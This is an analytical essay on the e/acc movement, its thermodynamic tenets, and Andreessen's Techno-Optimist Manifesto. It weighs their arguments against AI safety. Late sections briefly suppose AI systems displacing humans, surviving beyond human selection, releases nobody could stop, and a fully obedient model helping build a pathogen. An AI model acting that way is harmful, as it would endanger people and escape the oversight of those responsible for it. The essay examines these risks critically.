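# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement

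## What was effective accelerationism before the manifesto?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose members want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. It began in 2022 among a few pseudonymous Twitter accounts. Its best-known ally is the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023 and named two of e/acc's founders among its "patron saints". Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which has invested in dozens of AI companies by Mother Jones's count.

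One of the two founders, the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as @BasedBeffJezos, a play on the name of Amazon's Jeff Bezos. Few people knew who was behind the account until Forbes identified him in December 2023. In the podcast interview *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduces him as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and the founder of a computing start-up, Extropic.

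E/acc defined itself against AI safety and effective altruism. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and part of it prioritizes the risk from AI. Accelerationists call people who want to slow AI "decels" and people who expect it to end in catastrophe "doomers". They also reject EA's emphasis on charitable giving. @BasedBeffJezos wrote that "giving money to charity is a waste" and told followers to invest in start-ups instead.

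### Late nights on Twitter

In May 2022, @BasedBeffJezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism," according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024). Some replies were welcoming, while others were baffled or contemptuous. Verdon, who ran the account, later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". A Substack newsletter appeared the same month under four pseudonyms: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle.

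The tweet followed months of talk on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, and accounts of those months differ somewhat. Asparouhova places the first conversations in the early days of the Covid pandemic. In a Space preserved as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), Verdon dates them to 2021, at three in the morning, when secret work at Google X had left him isolated. He remembers the first blog post being on his own Substack, to which he then lost access. Yet the movement's founding text, Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, refers readers to "the original post by Swarthy", a name that is not among the four. Verdon credited the label e/acc to "Zesty", presumably @zestular, in a March 2023 Space that was informally transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Some discrepancies are to be expected, since the participants were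 joking in front of an audience of five or ten and had to reconstruct the conversations later.

The founders' motives varied too. In the March 2023 Space, Verdon recalled bonding with the others over mocking EA and AI safety. He also talked about gifted engineers crushed by Big Tech bureaucracy, and about people depressed by predictions of doom, some of whom, he had heard, had killed themselves. Bayeslord traced his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". By his account, which he called "super paraphrasing", the paper recommended a world government with a global panopticon. He feared that EA's wealthy backers were acquiring the power to build something like it.

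Bayeslord said the group had no time for 50,000-word rebuttals, so it published bare principles for sympathisers to agree with, which "helped minimize the attack surface area". Anyone who wants to test e/acc's reasoning therefore has to work mostly from one page of bullet points.

### The tenets of July 2022

That page is the *Notes*, which was published on Verdon's Substack on 10 July 2022. A catalogue entry credits it jointly to Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022). Verdon later said he wrote it as notes for himself while he was founding Extropic and thinking about thermodynamics.

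The argument starts with the origin of life. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, and it rises when free energy becomes waste heat. A living thing keeps itself in order by taking in free energy and shedding heat, which raises total entropy. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter driven by a persistent external source of energy, such as sunlight or an oscillating field, tends to settle into arrangements that absorb that energy well and shed it as heat. He calls this dissipative adaptation. Beff concludes from it that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

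Everything else in the tenets extends that step. Organisms replicate because more of them use up free energy faster, which makes evolution a special case of the principle. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since an intelligent organism can find new resources without waiting for its genes to change. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many minds. Markets direct resources to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.

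The political part rests on a theorem from genetics. Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If every rabbit leaves the same number of offspring, selection can't raise the average; the more they differ, the faster it rises. Beff applies this to economies, arguing that regulators suppress variance to make society easier to control, which slows its adaptation. He adds that they rely on crude models of a chaotic system and on information that degrades as it moves up the hierarchy. In the March 2023 Space, Verdon used Covid policy as an example. He said China committed to a single policy while American states tried many and, he asserted without figures, found the best trade-off much sooner.

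Effective accelerationists therefore believe people should have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and speed it toward its limit, the "technocapital singularity". They call this following the "will of the universe", a phrase that became the movement's signature, and they would do so whether or not the minds at the end of the process are biological.

The case against central control is the strongest part of this argument, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Friedrich Hayek made a version of it in economics. Fisher's theorem supports it less than Beff supposes. The theorem covers only heritable variance and leaves out changes in the environment. "Fitness" in the theorem means leaving descendants, and a product can do the equivalent in the market by being addictive as well as by being good. Selection also needs a population in which the failures die and others carry on. Verdon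 granted that more variance brings "more potential for downside", which is a large concession if there is no other civilisation to carry on when one fails.

Ignorance about complex systems is also a problem for accelerationists. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), a thermodynamic comparison of possible paths for humanity, considers the reply that a superintelligence would engineer its own safety margins. It objects that those margins would rest on past data about a world too interconnected to observe fully. It calls the accelerationist path "mathematically attractive but systemically fragile", though it also treats stagnation as fatal.

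### Does the physics favour complex life?

England's work builds on a relation that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. Film a process, then ask how likely the film is to happen in reverse. The answer depends on the heat $Q$ that the process gives off into surroundings at temperature $T$ (with $k$ as Boltzmann's constant):

$$\frac{P(\text{backward})}{P(\text{forward})}=e^{-Q/kT}$$

Billiard balls rolling to a stop on felt release an amount of heat that is tiny in everyday terms and colossal next to $kT$, so nobody ever sees a break rewind itself. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, turn this into a comparison between two possible futures, II and III, of a system that starts in state I:

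$$\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{II})}{P(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{III})}=\Delta\ln\Omega+\ln\frac{P_{\text{rev}}(\mathrm{II})}{P_{\text{rev}}(\mathrm{III})}+\Delta\Psi-\Delta\Phi$$

Each term on the right compares II with III. $\Omega$ counts microscopic arrangements, so it favors disorder. $P_{\text{rev}}$ is the chance of slipping back to the start. It is a proxy for the height of the barriers along the way, since states that are easy to leave are also easy to reach. $\Psi$ is the average heat released, in units of $kT$, and $\Phi$ is a penalty for heat that fluctuates a lot. E/acc's argument requires $\Psi$ to dominate, which happens in the equation only if the other terms are equal or small.

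Perunov and colleagues show the effect in a toy model. A particle sits in the middle of three energy wells, with equal barriers on both sides, and is equally likely to hop left or right. The left well and its barrier are then made to oscillate together, so that returning from either side stays equally hard. At the point in the cycle that most favors a hop to the left, it becomes $e^{\Delta E/2kT}$ times as likely as a hop to the right, where $\Delta E$ is the barrier height, and each such hop releases heat of $\Delta E/2$. The physicists designed this set-up so that dissipation and direction would go together. They add that much of the heat in driven systems comes from futile cycles, which produce no net change.

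Other physicists have criticized that gap. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". He notes that the mathematics makes a heat-releasing path likelier than its own reversal, but not necessarily likelier than a completely different path from the same starting point. He cites a simulation by England's own group in which a toy chemical system absorbed a lot of work and ended up in states that were worse at absorbing it. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, find no general positive link between entropy production and the things that keep organisms alive. In their examples of molecular motors, circadian cycles and sensory adaptation, extra dissipation sometimes worsens performance.

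*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed reply to e/acc itself. It accepts England's derivation but disputes how far it applies. Mercury receives and re-radiates roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does, but has no life. The difference lies in chemistry, which enters the equation through terms nobody can calculate for a planet. The theory also requires an outside force doing work on the system, and the universe as a whole has none that anyone knows of, which is a problem for a doctrine about the universe's will. And if entropy were the goal, life would be a poor means to it, because dropping a mass of nutrients into a black hole of stellar size yields far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. The essay's claim that life barely changes how much energy Earth dissipates is a little hasty, since forests are darker than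 sand and absorb more light, but the point about the universe does not depend on it. England's theory allows for life and may favour it in the right conditions, but it does not predict "greater and smarter civilizations".

Nothing in the theory favours speed either. The comparison above assumes a fixed period of time, and speed enters only through the barriers, which the theory takes as given. England also derived a generalised second law, which Marsh sets out, that gives the minimum heat an irreversible change must release. A system can release plenty of heat without making progress, as an idling engine does.

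### From what the universe does to what people should do

Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that statements about what does happen cannot alone establish what should happen, so the physics would not by itself show what people should do even if it were correct. High infant mortality was also natural, the LessWrong essay observes, and people were right to resist it. A reader commenting under the tenets imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body would return useful nutrients to the soil.

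Beff's wording hides the jump from physics to morality. Early in the notes, matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". By the time the "will of the universe" appears, civilisations are converting free energy "to utility". Replacing entropy, a physical quantity, with utility, which means what is useful or good for someone, introduces the doctrine's moral content.

Others have accepted the same thermodynamics as the accelerationists but drawn quite different instructions from it. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a study of the meaning of life from a cosmological perspective, traces thermodynamic ethics back to the Nobel-winning chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, whose imperative of 1912 began "Waste not free energy".

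Beff's argument is more defensible when read as conditional. At one point he writes about what to do "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Someone who already has that aim can reasonably look to physics for the means. But the aim is then a value that e/acc assumes, and it needs an argument like any other value.

The usual e/acc reply, that acceleration cannot be stopped, does not answer the objection. Mother Jones describes adherents as treating faster innovation as both inevitable and morally good, and bayeslord said in March 2023 that the process is "baked into how the universe operates". But if nobody can stop the process, it does not need a movement to support it. The LessWrong essay compares this to a person thrown from an aeroplane, who does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If people can stop the process, it is not a law of nature, and they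 need a reason not to stop it. The founders plainly believed it could be stopped. In the same Space, bayeslord called limits on AI chips a "massive risk" to acceleration and chip supply the most fragile point in the stack.

A narrower version of the claim, that firms and states that hold back will lose to those that don't, is persuasive. It gives each of them a prudent reason to keep going, but leaves open whether they should all agree to slow down.

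### Nick Land, with a happy ending

The idea of capitalism as an intelligence is older than e/acc, and a footnote in the tenets credits it to Nick Land, the British philosopher most associated with accelerationism. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the older accelerationist theories as holding that the only way to get past the problems of capitalism and technology is to intensify their dynamics. Some on the left hoped that this would break capitalism, while Land came to see capitalism as a process with its own momentum that need not serve people.

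Andreessen warned that he was no expert, but he outlined this fairly in the March 2023 Space. He said that science, finance and free inquiry came together a few centuries ago and set off an intelligence explosion, in which companies and markets were a crude AI that people built "the hard way". In Land's view, he said, this techno-capital machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind. Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, added that for Land the process might not be for humanity's benefit.

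E/acc keeps Land's view of capitalism as a machine but judges the machine to be good. When Masad said that capitalism "keeps giving" rather than collapsing under its contradictions, Andreessen added that it is "actually good", and Masad replied that this was the "effective" part of effective accelerationism. Verdon's version also promises that the machine will reward individuals with capital if they build something useful, whereas Land's bleak process has little place for the individual. Veterans of the older accelerationist scene were unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls the result "a centrist accelerationism" and cites with amusement a tweet in which Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, more or less says the same.

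### Andreessen joins

In March 2023, Andreessen was not sure whether he counted as e/acc. He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" who wanted more growth and more technology, unlike those on the left and right who wanted to speed things up in order to break them. He argued that stagnation had been the problem since the 1970s and had also made politics a fight over a fixed pie. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen's definition did not include thermodynamics, so Verdon, the movement's founder, had accepted that people could belong to it without adopting the thermodynamic argument on which he had based it.

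In June 2023 Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that argued for building AI quickly and against the fear that it would kill everyone. By late July reporters had noticed "e/acc" on his Twitter profile. In early September, more than a month before the manifesto, the Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that the tag was on Tan's profile too, and described it as Silicon Valley's latest obscure philosophy. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later judged that Andreessen's manifesto formalised a position that already had a following among technology executives and Twitter posters.

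## What does the manifesto take from e/acc, and where does it differ?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can supply growth for ever, because rich countries are losing population and resources run into limits. He considers free markets the best way to organise it, because entrepreneurs learn from prices what people want and competition makes them supply it more cheaply. Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology the techno-capital machine. With enough artificial intelligence and energy, he expects it to push most prices towards zero and let the planet support 50 billion people or more. He thinks six decades of organised pessimism stand in the way.

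### Two names on a list of 56

"In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", Andreessen tells readers to study 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical by first name and the "@" sign sorts before the letter A. A third Twitter account, @PessimistsArc, follows them, then Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. About a third of the saints are economists. The list also includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, and the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919, as Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* pointed out.

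Andreessen quotes neither e/acc founder in the body of the essay, though he names Hayek, Ricardo and Nordhaus for their economics and Carrie Fisher for a line about resentment. He also paraphrases Marinetti, replacing "poetry" with "technology". The terms "e/acc" and "effective accelerationism" never appear.

Andreessen comes closest to e/acc when he writes "We believe in accelerationism", which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its purpose is to fulfil the Law of Accelerating Returns, which he takes from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The law holds that technological advances feed on themselves, so the rate of advance keeps rising. It is odd for such a law to need deliberate propulsion, and e/acc's "will of the universe" has the same problem.

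### The manifesto beside the tenets

The manifesto's wording is closest to e/acc's on the subject of markets. In the tenets of July 2022, Beff concluded that capitalism is "a form of intelligence". Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", and both men describe it as adaptive and evolutionary. The idea goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who described markets as an order that arises without anyone designing it. Beff's footnote credits Land, who admires Hayek. "Hayek is the guy," Land told the philosopher Vincent Lê in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Lê notes that Ludwig von Mises, like Hayek an Austrian economist and one of the manifesto's patron saints, rejected the picture of the market as an autonomous machine and traced everything in it to individual decisions. "Discovery" is also Hayek's term for what competition does. He is the likeliest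 source for Andreessen's phrase, though Andreessen had talked with Verdon about capitalism as a crude AI in the March 2023 Space.

The manifesto's line "We believe in embracing variance" is the best candidate for a direct borrowing from e/acc. Variance is central to e/acc's tenets, while Hayek's argument is about knowledge. Andreessen uses the word once, next to "increasing interestingness", without defending the idea. Even this match is inconclusive. Venture capitalists have their own reasons to like variance, since one enormous success pays for dozens of failures.

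Andreessen bases his case against central control on "Hayek's Knowledge Problem". Buyers and sellers hold the information about what people need, and a central planner never receives it. Beff makes a similar case and adds that even a state with total surveillance would fail, because its officials could only use models that humans can understand. An AI planner might escape both objections. When Lex Fridman raised that possibility in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon replied that an AI chief executive with 10,000 direct reports would still struggle to combine all their information. The manifesto gives only Hayek's argument, without these later additions.

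On energy the two programmes are close in substance. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the consumption of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000, using nuclear fission now and fusion later. Fridman read Verdon an e/acc Substack post with four goals:

- harness more energy, in the short term almost certainly through fission;
- increase human flourishing through policies that favour population and economic growth;
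- create artificial general intelligence;
- develop transport to other planets and stars.

The manifesto contains versions of all four. But Andreessen takes the case for more people from the economist Julian Simon, and his precedent for a nuclear building programme is Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 plants. He never mentions e/acc's yardstick, the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Verdon and Andreessen also measure progress differently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon preferred energy to money because it is a physical quantity that is hard to game, while Andreessen writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices".

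Andreessen explains the upward spiral with ordinary economics. Specialisation and trade lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend, and their spending creates demand for new goods and more work. He draws on Kurzweil for the idea that the spiral accelerates, and credits Land with the name "techno-capital machine". A critic quoted by Observational Epidemiology (2023) objected that Land's term is just "techno-capital". Verdon used the longer phrase freely in the Fridman interview, so Andreessen may have picked it up from people in e/acc rather than from Land's books.

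The two spirals also had different endings. The one Verdon described in 2022, writing as Beff Jezos, led to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase that goes back to Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown". Andreessen's "never ends", and he insists that he is no utopian and that change happens "on the margin". By December 2023 Verdon had moved towards Andreessen's view, saying that he expected "just one big exponential" and no singularity at a definite date.

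### What Andreessen left out

The manifesto doesn't discuss thermodynamics. The word "entropy" does not occur, and "universe" appears only in the phrase "the universe of people who buy" a product. Andreessen thus avoids the doubtful physics of e/acc's tenets, but he also overlooks a real constraint. An average American uses energy at a rate of roughly 9 kilowatts. If 50 billion people on Earth each used 1,000 times that, they would release more than twice as much heat as the planet receives in sunlight. Fission and fusion would not help, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat.

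The manifesto drops e/acc's cosmic purpose along with its physics. Andreessen writes that technology's "ultimate mission" is "to advance life both on Earth and in the stars", but he means human life. He wants more people because they will have more ideas, and he wants them to flourish through excellence, using the Greek terms *eudaimonia* (flourishing) and *arete* (excellence). Beff also wants to reach the stars, but thinks consciousness will have to leave biological bodies to get there.

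Their politics differ too. Andreessen wants America and its allies to be strong, and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Beff barely mentions existing countries. A side note in the tenets describes a hoped-for archipelago of "network states" competing for members and capital.

The manifesto and e/acc differ most on who is in charge. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He later grants that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from people by making decisions for them, but says the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. The trade he offers is reasonable, but it gives up some of the control he says people will always have.

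His evidence that the machine serves people is economic. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, and the rest goes to society. He also relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. From this he concludes that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. But Nordhaus's figure describes past innovations, which needed people to run them. Ricardo's principle shows that humans would still have something to sell to far more capable machines, but it doesn't show that they would earn enough to buy food.

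### An awkward patron saint

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land writes of capitalism, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He describes a feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process that "grows in order to grow". Andreessen cites Land when describing an engine of abundance that serves humanity. The critic in Observational Epidemiology said this "gets Land exactly backwards".

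The critic also wondered whether Andreessen had read Land. That is a little unfair, since Andreessen had summarised Land's view accurately in the March 2023 Space. The manifesto's claim that the machine "is not anti-human" reads like a reply to Land, but Andreessen never says so, and someone who came to Land through the manifesto would expect the two to agree.

Land's more recent remarks fit the manifesto no better. In October 2025 he told Monica Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and dismissed optimism and pessimism as emotional categories (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*). He also said, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." That is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's "conscious and deliberate propulsion", even though the manifesto names him. On control, he is much closer to the e/acc tenets and Beff's advice to lean into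 the will of the universe. Lê, in *The No-Human Future*, thinks that accelerationists who dream of technology lifting humanity towards paradise have misunderstood accelerationism.

### Would Verdon accept a world without humans?

According to its tenets, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Beff wrote that parts of the movement, himself included, were post-humanist, and he predicted that people would one day see attachment to the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun circles the Earth. He argued that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the branches that evolved from it. He also dismissed the worry that our successors might have no inner life, arguing that unconscious "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary and thermodynamic disadvantage. He gave no evidence for this claim, but his case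 depends on it because he wants to spread consciousness, and unconscious successors would not do that.

Verdon gave a gentler account on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Fridman asked whether AI would replace humans, he said "we may dilute ourselves," but he thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside non-biological minds. Fridman then raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon answered that people had turned wolves into dogs, and that the market similarly selects for helpful AI because companies run the models that customers find useful. He also doubted that AI alone would beat humans and AI together.

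The comparison with breeding works only as long as humans choose which AI systems survive. Once AI systems buy services from one another, they may survive without being useful to people. Verdon also told Fridman that civilisation will converge on whatever arrangement of matter "leads to maximal growth". He predicted coexistence because he expected it to produce the most growth, and he did not say he would keep humans if something else grew faster.

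Eliezer Yudkowsky, well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, concluded that he and Verdon expected the same outcome and differed only in that Verdon called it good. Verdon's sympathisers thought this was a smear. They believed he trusted markets to keep AI friendly and that a catastrophe that left less consciousness in the world would be a loss by his own standards. They have a point, and in the interview Verdon also urged people to become "formidable as humans" so that neither AI nor aliens could disrupt them. He appears to accept the replacement of humans in principle, provided the successors are conscious, without advocating it.

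Few of his followers went even that far. Drawing on surveys, one critic estimated that perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles would accept human extinction. Andreessen's insistence on human mastery therefore separates him more from e/acc's founder than from most of its followers.

### An e/acc manifesto, or a market-liberal one?

Some of the press treated the essay as a statement of e/acc doctrine. Vice did so, but its account of e/acc is unreliable, because it names Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, as a proponent and attributes an open letter warning of an AI apocalypse to accelerationists. The day after the essay was published, David Meyer called it an "effective-accelerationist manifesto" in Fortune (*Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, 2023). He also called it, "more than anything else",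 a political-economic tract defending endless growth and libertarian capitalism.

That second description fits the text better. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, Dave Karpf recognised the argument from the early days of Wired in the 1990s, when its co-founder Louis Rossetto, one of the manifesto's 56 saints, accused the media and government of scaring people away from liberating technology. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* found "nothing new" in the essay and traced it to Andreessen's own earlier ones, including "It's Time to Build" (2020), whose title is also the manifesto's closing line.

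Xenogothic would see little difference between the manifesto and e/acc, since he regards e/acc as a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism for the age of AI. That description fits much of e/acc but leaves out its post-humanism, which would alarm most market liberals. Verdon defines e/acc more loosely. He described it to Fridman as a "very thin cultural framework" that people could develop in their own directions, and the definition he had approved in March 2023 was only a call for more growth and more technology. Andreessen's essay is an e/acc manifesto by that standard, but the standard is broad enough to include many things that economists wrote before 2022.

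If e/acc had never existed, the manifesto would lack two of its "patron saints", both pseudonymous Twitter accounts, and probably its line about variance. Andreessen might also not have called himself an accelerationist. Removing Hayek would do more damage, because the chapter on markets depends on his ideas. Andreessen did the two accounts a remarkable favour by endorsing e/acc as an ally, but the essay he wrote is a market-liberal one.

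## What case did the two make against AI safety, and how did critics answer?

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades under a dozen names. The first he lists, ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management", is "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He never estimates how big the risk is. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) takes most of the essay in stride but says that Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end.

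Four months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, "because it's not alive". Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, also called that essay a manifesto, so replies to the two are easy to confuse. In "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", a reply to the June essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agreed that much AI regulation would do harm and that AI could bring abundance. But he objected that Andreessen had questioned the motives of worried people without explaining how humans would control systems as capable as themselves. A venture investor made the same objection in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. They were right, because a chess program is not alive either and still beats people who are trying to win. Andreessen answered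 neither of them in the October manifesto.

Verdon at least explained why he would not put a number on the risk. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that civilisation is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow exponentially, and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures. He reasonably asks doomers to set out the chain of events that ends in catastrophe, with a probability for each step, and says that one step is usually physically impossible or very unlikely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded a start-up that aims to automate work, similarly complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers parables and vague theory in place of evidence. But if chaos rules out confident forecasts, nobody can be confident that AI is safe either. Verdon also broke his own rule minutes later, when he said that tyranny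 through concentrated AI had a "much higher likelihood" than the doomers' scenarios.

### Counting the cost of a year

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that an AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". His examples are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. The reasoning behind this is good. The victims of a regulator's delay are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug it approves, because nobody knows which of the dead a delayed drug would have saved. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum and one of the manifesto's more sympathetic critics, makes the same point about American drug approval and about delays to malaria vaccines.

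Neither Andreessen nor Verdon put figures on the argument, but round ones will do for an illustration. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives, out of some 8.2 billion people now alive:

$$\frac{0.1\times 60\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}}\approx 0.07\%$$

Among people now alive, the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, or one chance in 1,400. Even if AI could prevent every death, a reduction of 0.73 points would be enough. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should therefore accept the delay if it removes a hundredth of that risk. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 should refuse, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die because of the delay. The manifesto's lack of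 a risk estimate is therefore a serious gap.

The illustration may exaggerate the harm of delay, because delaying AI research by a year would not necessarily delay medicine by a year. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) discusses Andreessen's view that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and infrastructure. If he is right, hospitals and drug companies could keep saving lives with existing AI while the newest models were delayed.

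Counting future generations makes a much larger difference to the argument. Verdon appeals to them, speaking of a responsibility to the people whom a bigger civilisation could support. This appeal weakens his argument, because a year's delay would prevent relatively few of those lives, while extinction would prevent all of them. Barnett answers this objection more consistently. He thinks it largely arbitrary to rank human values above those of AI, so humanity's replacement by AI would not be a total loss, and he judges the benefits of faster AI to be commensurate with the existential risks. Andreessen can hardly make the same argument, because he insists that people will always be technology's masters.

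The best accelerationist reply is that delay may raise the risk. A country that pauses could let a less careful rival take the lead. Chips would pile up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt. Researchers also learn to control AI partly by studying capable models, and those models might help stop a pandemic in the meantime. Verdon said that slowing down until only a few players remained would be "far more unstable". If a year's delay added 0.07 percentage points of risk, the expected number of lives lost to it would double to 12 million.

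The dispute is over whether delay lowers the risk, and by how much, which surely depends on the kind of delay. One careful company stopping alone is very different from all the leading developers stopping under an agreement they can verify. When Andreessen calls delay "murder", he assumes the answer. His standard is also too broad, since it would make a murderer of an investor who funds a video game instead of a malaria vaccine.

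### The reactors that nobody built

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Its strictest form forbids a new technology until its makers have shown that it is safe. Andreessen calls the principle "deeply immoral" and says that it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. He also says, without giving a source, that its inventors meant to stop civilian nuclear power. Histories usually trace the principle instead to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when air pollution was a central concern.

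His example of nuclear power is stronger than his account of the history. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, whose smoke kills people even without an accident. Opponents of reactors considered possible accidents but overlooked the coal that utilities would burn instead. Verdon adds that Germany's green movement helped close the country's reactors and left it dependent on Russian oil. That claim is weaker, because the dependence that hurt Germany in 2022 was mostly on gas, much of it for heating and industry.

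But an extinction would leave nobody to learn lessons like those engineers took from Chernobyl. Nuclear history also includes the bomb, and Andreessen quotes Thomas Murray, an American atomic energy commissioner, who in 1953 praised the atom "packaged in weapons" as a shield. Governments never let the market distribute those weapons, and Andreessen does not suggest they should have. The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI is more like the reactor or the bomb.

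The history of other technologies supports Andreessen less well. The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto as a remedy for the pessimism of the 2010s, but in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he disputes several entries on its list of enemies. He is mainly an "active" optimist, who expects technology to improve life only if people choose the right policies, rather than a "passive" one, who expects it to do so whatever people do. He points out that consumer protection made meat, cars and air travel safe for the public. He also attacks an American environmental law that lets citizens delay projects in court for years, and proposes a competent bureaucracy that decides quickly instead.

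Smith also defends sustainability, with a story about a band of people who live off a grove of fruit trees. They learn to cook and eat the seeds for extra calories, then go hungry when the trees die out. Smith's solution is more technology, in this case farming, which would work if someone invented it before the last tree died.

The New Atlantis describes people in AI safety as followers of the precautionary principle. Some are, but their case does not depend on it. Someone who counts the harm from delaying AI can still reach the same conclusion by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning if they judge the risk to be high enough.

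### Many AIs or one?

Verdon's argument for competition draws on his earlier work in quantum computing. Because quantum computers are so sensitive to noise, engineers spread each piece of information over many components to keep a fault in one from doing lasting damage. Verdon wants power over AI spread out in the same way. He cites OpenAI as a warning, since a few board members nearly brought down the market leader in November 2023. He wants open-source models to stay close behind the best private ones so that no company can dominate the technology. He also argues that customers will avoid unreliable products and that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does.

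This is closer to the safety researchers' position than the insults suggest. Fridman read Verdon four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others: independent audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon had just endorsed liability. He expected private auditors to appear because customers would want proof of reliability, and he rejected the fixed share for safety as arbitrary.

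Liability, however, deters a company only from harms it could pay for, and only while there are courts to make it pay. Customers also favor models that are reliable for them. A model that follows every instruction perfectly would serve a customer trying to make a pathogen very well, and the people who would catch the disease have no say in the purchase.

Error correction also copes badly with faults that strike many components at once, and AI companies that train similar systems on similar data may well share faults. Verdon himself told Fridman that if the components are not good enough, adding more of them introduces more errors than it removes. The same may be true of AI developers. If 50 of them each had an independent 1% chance of releasing something that nobody could stop, the chance of at least one such release would be about 40%.

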